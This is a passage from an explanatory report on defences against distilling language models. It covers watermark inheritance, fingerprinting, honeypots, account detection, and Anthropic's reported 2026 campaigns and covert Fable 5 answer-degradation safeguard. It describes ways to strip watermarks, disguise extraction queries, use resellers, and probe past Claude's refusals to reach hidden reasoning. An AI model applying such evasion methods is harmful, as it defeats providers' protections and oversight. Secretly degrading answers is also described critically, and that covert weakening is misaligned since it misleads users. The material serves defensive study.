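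This inherited preference is weak, so the provider has to collect far more text. Reaching a z-score of 4.24 requires 65% green tokens in a sample of 200, but only 51.5% in a sample of 20,000. The green lists that follow different pairs of tokens are unrelated, so the student has a preference only after pairs that occurred in its training data. Sander and colleagues therefore score a token only if the pair before it is common in the teacher's watermarked text.

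For their main experiment, they had Llama-2-chat-7B write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a quarter of the vocabulary green and δ = 3. They trained an older Llama model on mixtures of marked and unmarked text. The table shows the share of training data that was marked and the resulting p-value, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the student had never seen marked text.

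| What the provider has | Suspect's weights are available | Suspect answers only in text |
|---|---|---|
| The answers the student trained on | 1% marked: p below 10⁻³⁰ | 1% marked: p below 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Other marked text from the same teacher | 5% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ | 10% marked: p below 10⁻⁵ |

With the weights, the provider can run watermarked text through the suspect model and check its prediction at every position. The tests scored 225,000 predictions this way. Without the weights, the provider has to query the model and score the text it generates. About 1.5 million generated tokens yielded 600,000 that could be scored, which would take around 10,000 queries at 100 tokens per answer.

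This test can falsely flag a model that was not trained on marked text if it counts phrases the model repeats from its prompts. The prompts come from marked text, so they are full of green tokens, and repeating them raises the share of green tokens in the model's output. When Sander and colleagues counted these repetitions, a model that had never been trained on marked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰. When they excluded the repetitions, the average was 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

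A watermark that is easy to detect in text can also be almost undetectable in a student model trained on that text. When the green list depended on one preceding token, the test of the student gave an average p-value of about 10⁻⁴⁴. The p-value rose to 10⁻¹⁰ with two preceding tokens and to about 0.04 with four, even though the watermark remained about equally easy to detect in the training texts. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about a billion possible pairs and about 10¹⁸ possible sequences of four, so any one sequence of four rarely appears often enough in training for the student to learn its green list. Pan and colleagues likewise found that students barely inherit watermarks with long windows. A provider that chose its watermark to identify AI-written essays may therefore learn little from it about distillation.

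The watermark had little effect on the student model's usefulness. The model averaged 15.7% on four tests when trained on fully watermarked data and 15.8% when trained on unmarked data, though on MMLU it scored 31.0% instead of 33.6%.

### Choosing marks that a student will learn

An ordinary green list raises the score of every green token equally, including tokens that neither teacher nor student would use at that point. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu, Robey and colleagues, 2026) concentrates the change on the tokens that will leave the strongest trace in a student. Its method adapts antidistillation sampling to make the student write more green tokens instead of making it worse at maths.

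The provider again uses a proxy student. The ideal score for a token would be the same inner product as before, with the gradient of the proxy's total probability of green tokens in place of the gradient of its loss. But the green list changes at every position, so the provider can't compute that gradient once in advance, and scoring a whole vocabulary this way is slow. If one assumes that changes to different tokens' scores don't affect each other and are all equally easy to learn, the formula reduces to

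Δ(x) = q(x) · (1 − L) for a green token, and
Δ(x) = −q(x) · L for a red one,

where q(x) is the proxy's probability for the token and L is its total probability for all green tokens. The teacher adds λΔ(x) to the token's log-probability before sampling. This takes one ordinary run of the proxy per token.

In the following made-up case, L is 40%.

| Token | List | Proxy's probability | Green-list bonus | Fingerprint score |
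|---|---|---|---|---|
| So | Red | 60% | 0 | −0.24 |
| Then | Green | 30% | δ | 0.18 |
| stamped | Green | 10% | δ | 0.06 |

The green list boosts "Then" and the senseless "stamped" equally, while the fingerprint boosts "Then" three times as much as "stamped". With λ at 140, as in the main test of detection rates, these scores change the log-probabilities by −34, 25 and 8, so the teacher would write "Then" almost every time. At this strength, the fingerprint almost entirely determines the teacher's choice wherever the proxy gives a red word and a green one similar probabilities.

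To test a suspect, the provider measures the average probability, g, that it gives to green tokens in n different contexts, or samples one token in each context if it can't see the probabilities. The p-value is at most

e^(−2n(g − γ)²).

With 20,000 contexts, γ = 0.5 and g = 0.515, the formula gives e⁻⁹, or about 1 in 8,000. The z-test would give about 1 in 90,000 for the same number of sampled green tokens, so the formula is more conservative.

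Xu and colleagues used the same 7-billion-weight teacher as the tests of antidistillation sampling and had it solve GSM8K's 7,473 training problems. They trained 100 students on fingerprinted answers and 100 on unmarked ones. In the most realistic setting, the students came from a different model family than the proxy, answered only in text, and had trained on answers the provider couldn't identify. The test detected 55% of the students trained on fingerprinted answers and flagged none of the 100 trained on unmarked answers. An ordinary green-list watermark detected 24%.

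Achieving these rates made the teacher much less accurate. The fingerprinted teacher solved 67% of the problems and the green-list teacher 66%, while the same teacher scored 87% to 90% without a defence in the experiments described earlier. The threshold was also set to whatever value produced no false alarms among the students trained on unmarked answers. Even with a threshold fixed in advance, zero false alarms among 100 models would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%.

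Sander and colleagues got far stronger results with a weaker watermark, using δ = 3 where the green list here used δ = 6. They trained on about 14 million tokens of varied conversation. The few thousand school maths solutions used here give the student model less text to learn from and the teacher model fewer words to choose between, which probably explains most of the difference. A large distillation campaign would look more like Sander and colleagues' experiment.

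Xu and colleagues suggest fingerprinting only the responses to traffic that looks like model extraction, to spare honest customers. Some of the attacker's requests will escape suspicion, so the student may train on a mix of marked and unmarked responses, and in tests the fingerprint weakened as the marked share fell. The fingerprint also doesn't deter copying by itself, since it barely reduced the student's maths performance when the proxy and the student were the same model.

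### Feeding the attacker useless facts

A provider can also plant knowledge instead of word preferences. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a "knowledge honeypot" that does this to waste an attacker's query budget, but does not test any suspect model afterwards.

It targets attackers who read each answer, pick out the names and concepts in it, and ask about those next. The provider prepares a network of 1,500 true but useless topics for a field. In medicine, these include humoral pathology, the old theory that an imbalance of bodily fluids causes disease. A program scores each session for signs of extraction, such as long queries, words like "define" and "explain", and sustained activity. Once the score passes a threshold, the provider adds a sentence mentioning one of the useless topics to its answers. If the attacker asks about it, the reply mentions three more.

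The protected model was GPT-4.1 and the attacker had 500 queries. Across five tests in medicine, finance and law, the copy's agreement with GPT-4.1 fell from 44.0% to 37.8% on average. In a medical run with 200 queries, about 90% of the queries sent after detection were on the useless topics.

The defence had much less effect on attackers who worked from a fixed list of questions. An attacker who split the 500 queries among 20 sessions lost only about one point of agreement. None of 8,242 ordinary benchmark questions triggered the detector, but these were asked separately, and the suspicion score builds up over a session. In a further test with heavy legitimate users, 95% of the scores were at or below 0.57, close to the 0.6 threshold above which customers would start seeing remarks about medieval medicine.

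The planted facts would be weak evidence of copying because they are true and publicly available. A student could have learned about humoral pathology from an encyclopedia, but it could not have learned a secret green list from a public source.

### What rewriting and mixing do to the mark

An attacker can rewrite the watermarked answers before training a student model on them. Pan and colleagues found that ordinary paraphrasing weakens the watermark the student inherits but doesn't fully remove a strong one. It also usually makes the student worse, because the paraphrasing model writes less well than the teacher. Attacks that first estimated which words the watermark favours removed the inherited watermark in every setting, and one did so with almost no loss of quality. Liu and colleagues also report that rewriting can weaken both the evidence of copying and the student.

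An attacker may be able to weaken a watermark without deliberately rewriting the outputs. Pan and colleagues found that mixing answers from several providers, each with its own key, made every watermark harder to detect while the student stayed just as capable. Using another model to expand summaries into full reasoning traces also replaces most of the provider's wording, so a watermark based on word choice is unlikely to survive.

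Further training on clean data can weaken the evidence of copying without removing it. Sander and colleagues took a student whose first training set was 10% marked and trained it further on conversations written by people. The average p-value rose from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which is still strong evidence. Their test was also much weaker when the provider guessed the wrong kind of text. For a student trained on marked English, the p-value was below 10⁻⁵⁰ when they tested in English, but about 0.008 in the other language where the test was weakest. A provider that doesn't know which language was copied can combine tests in several.

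### The impossibility theorem

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under two assumptions, a determined attacker can remove any watermark without having the key or even knowing which scheme the provider uses.

One assumption is that the attacker has a program that can tell whether a changed answer responds to the prompt at least as well as the original. The other is that the attacker can make small random changes, such as replacing a phrase, that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and that a long series of these changes can reach any other good answer.

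The attacker makes a change, keeps it if the quality holds up, and repeats. This is a random walk among good answers. After enough steps, the text no longer depends on the starting point, just as a well-shuffled deck no longer depends on its original order. The secret key influenced only the starting point, so the final text is independent of the key, and the detector flags it no more often than it flags unwatermarked text. If the detector's false-positive rate is ε, the attacker succeeds with a probability close to 1 − ε.

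A provider can't get around this result by accepting a high false-positive rate, because it would then accuse innocent writers. Questions with only one good answer are not much of an exception, because although the attacker can't change the answer, the provider can't watermark it either. The proof also doesn't require the new text to keep the meaning of the old. If the prompt asks for an essay, the attacker can substitute any essay that deserves the same grade.

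In the experiments, a small model suggested replacements for phrases in 200-token news texts, and other models checked the quality. For the green-list watermark, the average z-score fell from 6.2 to 1.6, below the usual detection thresholds. GPT-4 rated the original texts only slightly higher.

The theorem is about whether one text passes as unmarked, but a student is trained on many. A z of 1.6 is unremarkable in a single text, but 100 independent texts of the same length averaging 1.6 would have a combined z of 16. A student trained on thousands of them could still inherit a detectable bias. A longer walk would remove more of the watermark, as the theorem allows, but every step needs an edit and a quality check, and a distiller may have a million answers to clean.

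The assumption about quality is also harder to meet in distillation. A grader might rate two explanations equally while missing the detail that made the teacher worth copying. In maths, the attacker can check the final answer, but a weaker model that edits the reasoning may introduce errors that checking the answer won't reveal.

However, a student inherits only a diluted form of the watermark, so the attacker may need to do far less cleaning than the theorem requires, as Pan and colleagues' results suggest. The theorem gives good reason to doubt that a watermark can survive in every rewritten answer, but whether enough survives to identify a student depends on the scheme, the amount of data and how much the attacker is willing to spend.

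### What a positive test proves

A p-value of 1 in 100,000 means that a model with no connection to the key would produce such a result once in 100,000 tests. It is not the probability that the developer is innocent. Testing more models also produces more false alarms. With a threshold of 1 in 100, a provider should expect two among 200 unrelated models. In one of Xu and colleagues' comparisons, fingerprinting lowered the typical p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. A p-value of 0.01 might justify investigating a developer, but not accusing it of copying.

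If the p-value is tiny and the provider has properly excluded repetitions, the best explanation is that the student trained on watermarked text. The test doesn't show who collected that text or whether they broke any rules by collecting it.

An innocent developer could acquire marked text in several ways. Sander and colleagues mention crowd workers who use ChatGPT to do their tasks, so a company that pays for human writing may unknowingly receive model output. Developers also share collections of instructions and answers generated with commercial models. In the experiments above, a fine-tuning set with 10% marked text was enough for a positive result without access to the weights, and a popular public collection could easily supply that much. Stray marked pages in a web crawl would make up a much smaller share, but the experiments tested fine-tuning rather than training from scratch, so they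 don't show what share would be too small to produce a positive result.

A provider can use saved answers to narrow down which account a student's training data came from. In a test with 5% marked data, the p-value was about 10⁻⁶ when only 0.1% of the provider's test text had been in the student's training set, and below 10⁻³⁰ when 10% had been. If one account's answers give a far stronger signal than everyone else's, the student probably trained on them. However, the account holder may have published the answers, and someone else may have downloaded them.

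Giving every account its own key would link a suspect model to an account more directly, but the provider would then have to test the model against every key. With a million accounts, a false-positive threshold of 1 in 100,000 would produce about ten false matches per model, so the provider would need much stronger evidence to identify any one account as the source.

Somebody might also plant the evidence. *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) calls a watermark unforgeable if a person who can request marked outputs, but doesn't have the secret key, has almost no chance of producing a text unrelated to those outputs that passes the detector. Green lists don't meet this standard, because an attacker who can estimate the favoured words could use them to forge the mark as well as avoid them to remove it. A distilled student also produces a kind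 of forgery, because its own writing carries a faint version of the teacher's mark. Even an unforgeable watermark wouldn't protect a developer from being framed, since a rival could buy genuine marked answers and slip them into a data set that the developer is likely to use.

A negative result proves even less. In the test above, the fingerprint missed 45% of the copies, even though no attacker was trying to remove it. The provider can also detect copying only of answers it marked before sending, not of older ones. And it needs some access to the suspected model. Published weights are best, but an API is enough if its owner tolerates thousands of odd-looking queries. If a company uses its copy only internally, the provider can't test it.

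## Distillation campaigns against Claude: detection, refusal and degraded answers

A provider can use a watermark only after someone has trained a model on its answers. While someone is still collecting the answers, the provider can look for the accounts responsible, refuse their requests, or return weaker answers. Anthropic tried versions of all three in 2026 and published a good deal about the results.

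### What Anthropic reported

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the accounts broke its regional rules as well as its terms of service.

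That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A programmer who works with Claude every day could easily send more than that in a month, so it is hard to tell from a single account's volume whether its owner is a distiller.

Freifeld's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report from June, describes a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of collecting more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) put Alibaba's total for May to July at over 151 million. It also named six other companies and gave totals for five of the seven. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

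| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba figures cover overlapping periods. Even if the later count includes all 28.8 million exchanges reported in the letter, it adds more than 120 million others. Either the collection sped up after early June, or Anthropic later recognised traffic it had missed.

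All these figures are Anthropic's own. In February it said it had identified the companies from IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and in some cases from what other firms had seen on their platforms. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched metadata from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. But neither disclosure includes the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attributions. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses, and it cites the campaigns as a reason for export controls on advanced chips. Fortune (2026) reported the February accusations and noted that Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, who said it had downloaded their books from pirate libraries to train its models.

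The number of exchanges shows how heavily a company used Claude, but is only a rough guide to how much training data it obtained for its student model. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as the work of their own models. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in one ten-day period, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Alibaba also used Claude for ordinary engineering help with its research.

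It shows even less about what the student learned. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that distilling a frontier model can help a student acquire dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, even when the exchanges contain little about either subject, because better general reasoning helps with almost every task. The report gives no scores for these experiments. It is plausible that so few exchanges were enough, since Ding and colleagues trained a student with 32 billion weights on only about 17,000 traces, though improving a much larger model would probably take more.

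### What the companies did with the answers

A provider normally can't see the cleaning and grading, but Anthropic could describe some of it because the companies used Claude for that work too. Over ten days in June, Zhipu sent 770,609 exchanges through a program that used Claude to clean up reasoning it had already collected from Claude. It also had Claude grade other models' outputs, filter training data, and write new tasks with solutions and tests.

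Xiaomi recorded conversations between its own models and their users, then replayed them through Claude to get better answers. It also used Claude to turn long conversations into cleaner training examples and to judge the quality of answers. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and then launch and monitor the training runs. Alibaba turned the transcripts it saved into supervised fine-tuning data, which Anthropic says helped train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

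If these companies had cleaned the data with their own models, Anthropic would have had much less to report. The experiments with small models that delete junk or expand summaries showed that open models are good enough for many such jobs. Other distillers may also learn from the published September findings to keep this work on their own machines.

Some of the collected output consisted of grades rather than text to imitate. Anthropic reported in February that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, which provides the reward for reinforcement learning. A grade of 7 out of 10 contains no reasoning to summarise and is too short to carry a watermark. A provider could spoil the grades, like a classifier's labels, only by misleading honest customers too.

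Fresh answers were valuable to MiniMax. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

### Transcripts for sale

Most of the companies reached Claude through proxy services that open large numbers of accounts and resell access. Some of these services also save users' prompts and Claude's answers. For example, a web designer with no plans to train a model might use a cheap reseller to ask Claude for help with a page layout. The reseller, which owns the account, could keep a copy of the exchange and later sell it to an AI company that has never sent Claude a request.

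The provider then can't find anything suspicious in the request, because it is genuine. Closing the reseller's account prevents sales of new material but doesn't affect existing copies. A watermark with a separate key for each account, as discussed in the previous section, would identify the reseller but not the company that trained on the text.

Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, who got them from applications and routing services that logged their users' conversations. It also says that MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The service offers models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from Chinese companies, not even MiniMax, and Anthropic infers that it exists to collect users' exchanges with the models. That suspicion is reasonable, but a business that only wanted to profit from resale might offer the same selection, since its customers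 can get Chinese models elsewhere.

The campaigns also harm people who use these services or the forwarded models. Xiaomi's replayed sessions contained names, contact details and company data from hundreds of users, who wrote in at least a dozen languages. An engineer who believed they were using Moonshot's Kimi model revealed internal code and working passwords from several large Chinese companies, and all of it went to Anthropic.

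### Finding and closing accounts

A request for help analysing a data set looks harmless on its own, but not when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of accounts. Anthropic therefore uses classifiers to spot suspicious requests and tools to compare activity across accounts. It looks for very high volume in a few subjects, repetitive wording, and content well suited to training a model. DeepSeek's accounts, for example, sent synchronised traffic in identical patterns and used the same payment methods.

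By September, Anthropic was trying to link suspicious accounts to a particular organisation before acting, instead of banning proxy accounts one by one. Anthropic can then close many accounts at once, which gives the operator fewer chances to work out which behaviour exposed an account. But the operator can keep collecting outputs while Anthropic investigates.

Anthropic also asks some customers to prove who they are. Signs of resale, or of use from China, Russia or Iran, can trigger the check, and accounts that fail it lose access. In February it said that operators most often opened fraudulent accounts through student, security-research and start-up programmes, and that it had therefore tightened verification for these, which means extra checks for honest applicants too.

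Operators replace accounts that are banned. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, paid for with virtual cards and connected through home internet addresses. When Anthropic banned them, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. In a separate case involving a platform for biology researchers, the operator regained access within days of a ban and was using new identities within weeks.

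Quick bans can still make collection more expensive. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. Suppose a replacement account costs $20 (an invented price). If it lasts ten days at that rate, it adds about a quarter of a cent to each exchange, or 4% of the 6.2 cents that a typical call to Claude Fable 5.2 cost in the earlier example. If Anthropic closes it after one day, it adds 2.4 cents, or 38%. Anthropic says many operators pay with stolen cards. These operators avoid the price of the calls, so replacing accounts may be their main expense.

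Even if Anthropic's newer methods cut collection by 99%, the top of the range it has reported, a campaign the size of Alibaba's would still yield about 1.5 million exchanges.

### When most flagged accounts are innocent

A detector that classifies nearly every account correctly can still be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. If 5,000 of a provider's one million accounts belonged to distillers, a detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag 4,750 distiller accounts and 9,950 others.

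| | Distillers | Honest customers |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 5,000 | 995,000 |
| Flagged | 4,750 | 9,950 |
| Not flagged | 250 | 985,050 |

The detector flags 14,700 accounts, and about two thirds of them (9,950) belong to honest customers. Honest customers outnumber distillers 199 to 1, so a small error rate among honest customers produces more flags than a high detection rate among distillers.

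Bayes' rule gives the same result in terms of odds:

odds after a flag = odds before × (0.95 / 0.01).

Before the flag, the odds that an account belongs to a distiller are 1 to 199. The flag multiplies them by 95, to 95 to 199, or about 1 to 2. A second signal of the same strength would multiply them by 95 again, to about 45 to 1, so only about 2% of accounts with both signals would be innocent. This is why it helps to combine the content of requests with payment details, addresses and timing.

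The second multiplication is valid only if the two signals are independent among honest customers, and often they won't be. For example, a law firm might run thousands of similar contracts through Claude from 50 accounts, all paid for with one company card. It would show both signals, repetitive requests and a shared payment method, for the same innocent reason.

A provider can also follow a flag with an identity check instead of a ban. Suppose 90% of flagged distillers fail the check, along with 5% of flagged honest customers, who may lack the right documents or refuse to send them. The provider then closes the accounts of 4,275 distillers and about 500 honest customers. The other 9,450 honest customers lose some time and privacy but keep their access. However, 725 distillers are still active, including the 250 the detector never flagged.

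At Alibaba's peak rate of 850 exchanges per account per day, those 250 accounts alone would gather the 10,000 responses used in the trace-inversion experiments in little more than an hour.

The detector's flags also become less reliable as the provider drives out distillers. If nine tenths of them leave and the error rates stay the same, the next round will flag 475 distillers and 9,995 honest customers, so 95% of the flagged accounts will be innocent. To keep the same proportion of correct flags, the provider has to cut the false-alarm rate about as fast as the number of distillers falls.

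The numbers in this example are invented, and Anthropic's September report gives no error rates for its distillation classifiers.

### Hiding among ordinary queries

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that a provider can always detect extraction from the queries alone, even with better classifiers. Karchmer's *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses* (2023) studies defences that analyse the distribution of a client's queries. It calls a defence complete if honest clients can use the model freely, and sound if it catches attackers and prevents them from reconstructing the model.

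A defence with both properties would limit attackers to queries that resemble honest ones. Computer scientists believe that some models are too hard to learn from such queries. If they are right, the provider of such a model could prove that nobody can copy it efficiently.

The theorem shows that, for a large class of models, no efficient defence of this kind can be both sound and complete, even in a basic sense of completeness. The class includes any model that can be represented by a decision tree whose number of branches grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of input features. The result depends on an assumption about a problem called Learning Parity with Noise (LPN).

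In LPN, someone has a secret string of bits and releases clues about it. Each clue lists a random set of positions and whether they contain an odd or even number of 1s. If the secret is 1011, the clue for the first two positions is "odd" and the clue for the last three is "even". With enough correct clues, anyone can solve for the secret with ordinary algebra, much as the attackers solved for the weights of logistic regression.

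If a random tenth of the clues are false, the chance that all 500 clues the algebra needs for a 500-bit secret are true is 0.9^500, or about 1 in 10²³. Many cleverer methods exist, but none known is fast for long secrets. The theorem needs a strong version of the assumption, roughly that even an attacker whose running time grows almost exponentially with the length of the secret cannot solve LPN.

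An attacker can use this difficulty to disguise a query. For example, suppose a model reports only whether an odd or even number of certain features are present. Its answer for a combination of inputs then follows from its answers for the separate inputs. The attacker first sends many random inputs. It then takes the input it wants answered, adds a secret selection of the random ones, flips a few features at random, and sends the result. Because the attacker knows which inputs it added, it can subtract their answers to recover the one it wanted, though the flipped features occasionally cause errors.

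The provider sees inputs that all look random. It would have to solve the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem to discover that one of them is a disguised combination of the others. Karchmer uses a more elaborate form of this method, known as covert learning, for decision trees. The attacker doesn't need to know which defence the provider has chosen and can prepare all its queries in advance.

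Nobody has proved that LPN is hard. In *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, last revised in September, Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026) still describe its hardness as a foundational assumption in cryptography and try to justify it better. A fast algorithm for LPN would invalidate the proof that rules out a good detector, but it would not show that one exists.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to Claude, because a language model is not a small decision tree and honest customers don't send random strings of features. Karchmer's defences also rely only on queries, while Anthropic uses payment records, addresses and identity documents as well. Payment records can expose an attacker who pays for 500 accounts with the same card, even if every query is perfectly disguised.

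Distillers of language models can more simply make their queries look ordinary by using ordinary people's queries. When DeepSeek forwarded its customers' coding requests, or SenseTime bought saved conversations, the text that reached Claude came from people who wanted the answers. No classifier can distinguish such requests from honest ones by their content, whether or not learning parity with noise (LPN) is hard.

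### Refusing by subject

A provider can refuse certain subjects to everyone, so that it doesn't have to determine who is asking. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a model then available only to a small group of vetted partners. Fable adds classifiers that detect sensitive requests. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Fable routed certain requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model.

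Anthropic says degraded answers defeated one campaign. Zhipu wanted to improve its models' hacking skills before releasing GLM 5.3, so it wrote security puzzles for stronger models to solve. It tried Fable first but gave up on it after the cyber safeguards degraded the results. Its employees then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, expressly because they considered those models' safeguards weaker.

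If Anthropic has read the employees' reasons correctly, this is good evidence that the safeguards protected Fable's cyber skills. It is weaker evidence that they defend against distillation, because the classifiers that stopped Zhipu block hacking requests from anyone. These classifiers would not have protected Fable's ability to write ordinary software, the kind of skill that most of these campaigns were after. The main effect was that Zhipu carried on with other models instead.

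Handing a distillation request to Opus 4.8 protects only the capabilities that Fable has beyond those of Opus. That difference was large in some areas. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two new models reports scores of 55% for Mythos 5 and 34% for Opus 4.8 on a set of research-level maths problems. But Opus models were the main target of the campaigns described in September, so a distiller who received an Opus answer still had an answer worth saving.

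The same document gives a rough idea of how the safeguards affect honest users. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing real software, Fable scored 80% and the less restricted Mythos 80.3%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks done by typing commands, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88%. A safeguard interrupted 20.9% of Fable's Terminal-Bench attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Anthropic acknowledges that it put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch the model sooner.

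### Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard

One of Fable's safeguards was originally hidden from users. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quotes the first version of the system card, which said that Anthropic would limit Claude's effectiveness for requests "targeting frontier LLM development". The card's examples were building systems for the first stage of a model's training, distributing training across many machines, and designing AI chips.

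The hidden measure was for people who wanted help building a competing model, whether or not they planned to train it on Claude's answers. People sometimes describe it as a secret measure against distillers, but the card listed distillation attempts separately, with cybersecurity and biology, where users would know that a safeguard had been applied. Like antidistillation sampling, the hidden measure altered answers instead of refusing to give them, though only for some customers.

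Fable itself would still answer, but less well. The card named three possible methods. Anthropic could change the request before it reached the model, apply a small set of retrained weights, or add a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal state to push its behaviour in one direction. Some early prototypes caused Mythos 5's reasoning to fail repeatedly, which Anthropic also tracked as a possible sign of distress in the model. Anthropic said the launched version did not increase these signs. It estimated that the measure would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

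Objections came within hours, both from researchers critical of Anthropic and from safety experts who usually side with it, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The next day, Anthropic told Fortune it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

Anthropic kept the restriction itself. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended it by pointing to its ban on using Claude to build competing systems and to the risk that foreign adversaries would use Claude to improve their chips. The revised system card explains how the visible version works. In Anthropic's apps, a restricted request goes to the latest Opus model, and the user learns which model answered. Through the API, the request fails by default, and the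 customer's program receives a reason in a standard category. Developers can choose to have another model answer automatically.

### Whether to tell the suspect

Anthropic's published reasons explain why it wanted to restrict these requests, but not why it wanted to hide the restriction. The best argument for hiding it is that a refusal gives an attacker useful feedback. In one campaign described in the September report, a company sent Claude over 12,000 test requests, each trying a different way to get at its hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company used the methods that worked in a larger campaign. If Claude had given convincing but poor answers instead of refusing, the company would have had to judge the quality of 12,000 answers to find out which methods had worked.

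A labelled refusal is even easier to use, because a program can read the label and send the request somewhere else. The biology platform mentioned earlier did this, sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. A distiller who doesn't know that an answer has been weakened may also train on it and waste computing time.

That advantage depends on attackers not checking the answers, and the earlier experiments give little reason to expect that. An attacker can run the code in an answer, compare the answer with a known solution, or send the same question from an account with an innocent history. Anthropic had also announced the measure in a public document, so any careful attacker knew that some answers might be weaker than they looked, even if they didn't know which ones.

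Honest users are less able to notice degraded answers. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* mentions researchers' concern that they had spent tokens and money on a model that wasn't doing what they expected. A user who gets a refusal can switch to another model at once, but one who gets a subtly bad design for a training system may work on it for weeks before finding the fault, and may never suspect the model.

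Critics quoted in Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* worried that the restrictions, and especially their secrecy, would hold back academic research. A scientist who measures Fable's abilities or uses it in an experiment could publish wrong results without knowing that a safeguard had affected them.

Secrecy also prevents the provider from learning about its mistakes. In the example with a million accounts, the detector wrongly flagged 9,950 honest customers. If the provider openly refuses their requests, many will complain, and it can use the complaints to correct the classifier, but customers whose answers are secretly weakened have nothing specific to complain about. Users can now report such errors because Anthropic made the safeguard visible, though it warned that they might see more false alarms while it refined its classifiers.

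Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's, which would advance the frontier and concentrate power. Making the safeguard visible doesn't answer that objection. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, said the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that companies exaggerate the dangers of AI to justify monopolistic behaviour. Ball's complaint was partly about trust, which a published rule and a visible refusal can at least partly restore.

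The hidden version would have damaged trust more than the estimate of 0.03% of traffic suggests. Fable, like any model, sometimes gives poor answers for no particular reason. Once customers know that the provider sometimes weakens answers on purpose and won't say when, anyone who works on machine learning has to wonder whether each poor answer was deliberate, even though no safeguard affected the great majority of them.

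## Contracts and law as control over collected outputs

When customers accept a provider's terms of service, they make a promise about how they will use the model's outputs, and that promise still applies after they receive them. It binds only the people who made it. To enforce the promise, the provider has to find the customers who broke it and prove that they did.

### Who has agreed to the terms

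OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic restricts training competing systems without its permission, according to the Reuters investigation *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026). A teacher may therefore use Claude's solution to an algebra problem in class, but a rival company would need Anthropic's permission to train a chatbot on it.

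To win damages for breach of contract, a provider has to show that the defendant agreed to the terms, broke them and caused a loss. In the earlier example of the web designer who uses Claude through a cheap reseller, the reseller opened the account and accepted Anthropic's terms. The designer may have seen only the reseller's terms, and the AI company that later buys the saved conversation may not have agreed to any terms.

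Anthropic could sue the reseller, if it can find the person behind a false name. It could also sue the buyer for inducing the reseller to break its contract, but it would have to show that the buyer knew of the contract and deliberately caused the breach. This would be easier to show against a company that ordered a million conversations in advance than against one that bought an existing collection.

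The loss is also hard to prove. The provider was paid for its answers, so its loss is the business it later loses to the student model. The size of that loss depends on how much the student learned from those answers rather than from the rest of its training. A court order to stop using the answers might be worth more to the provider than damages.

Copyright law can also block a contract claim. X, formerly Twitter, sued Bright Data, a company that collects and sells web data, for breaking terms that forbade copying public posts. In 2024 a federal judge in California dismissed the case. The judge reasoned that X's users owned the posts, and that X could not use state contract law to create a private copyright system. A distiller could make the same argument about answers in which the provider owns no copyright. Other courts don't have to follow that decision, and a provider that generates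 each answer on request has a better case than a website that hosts other people's posts.

### Copyright in machine-written text

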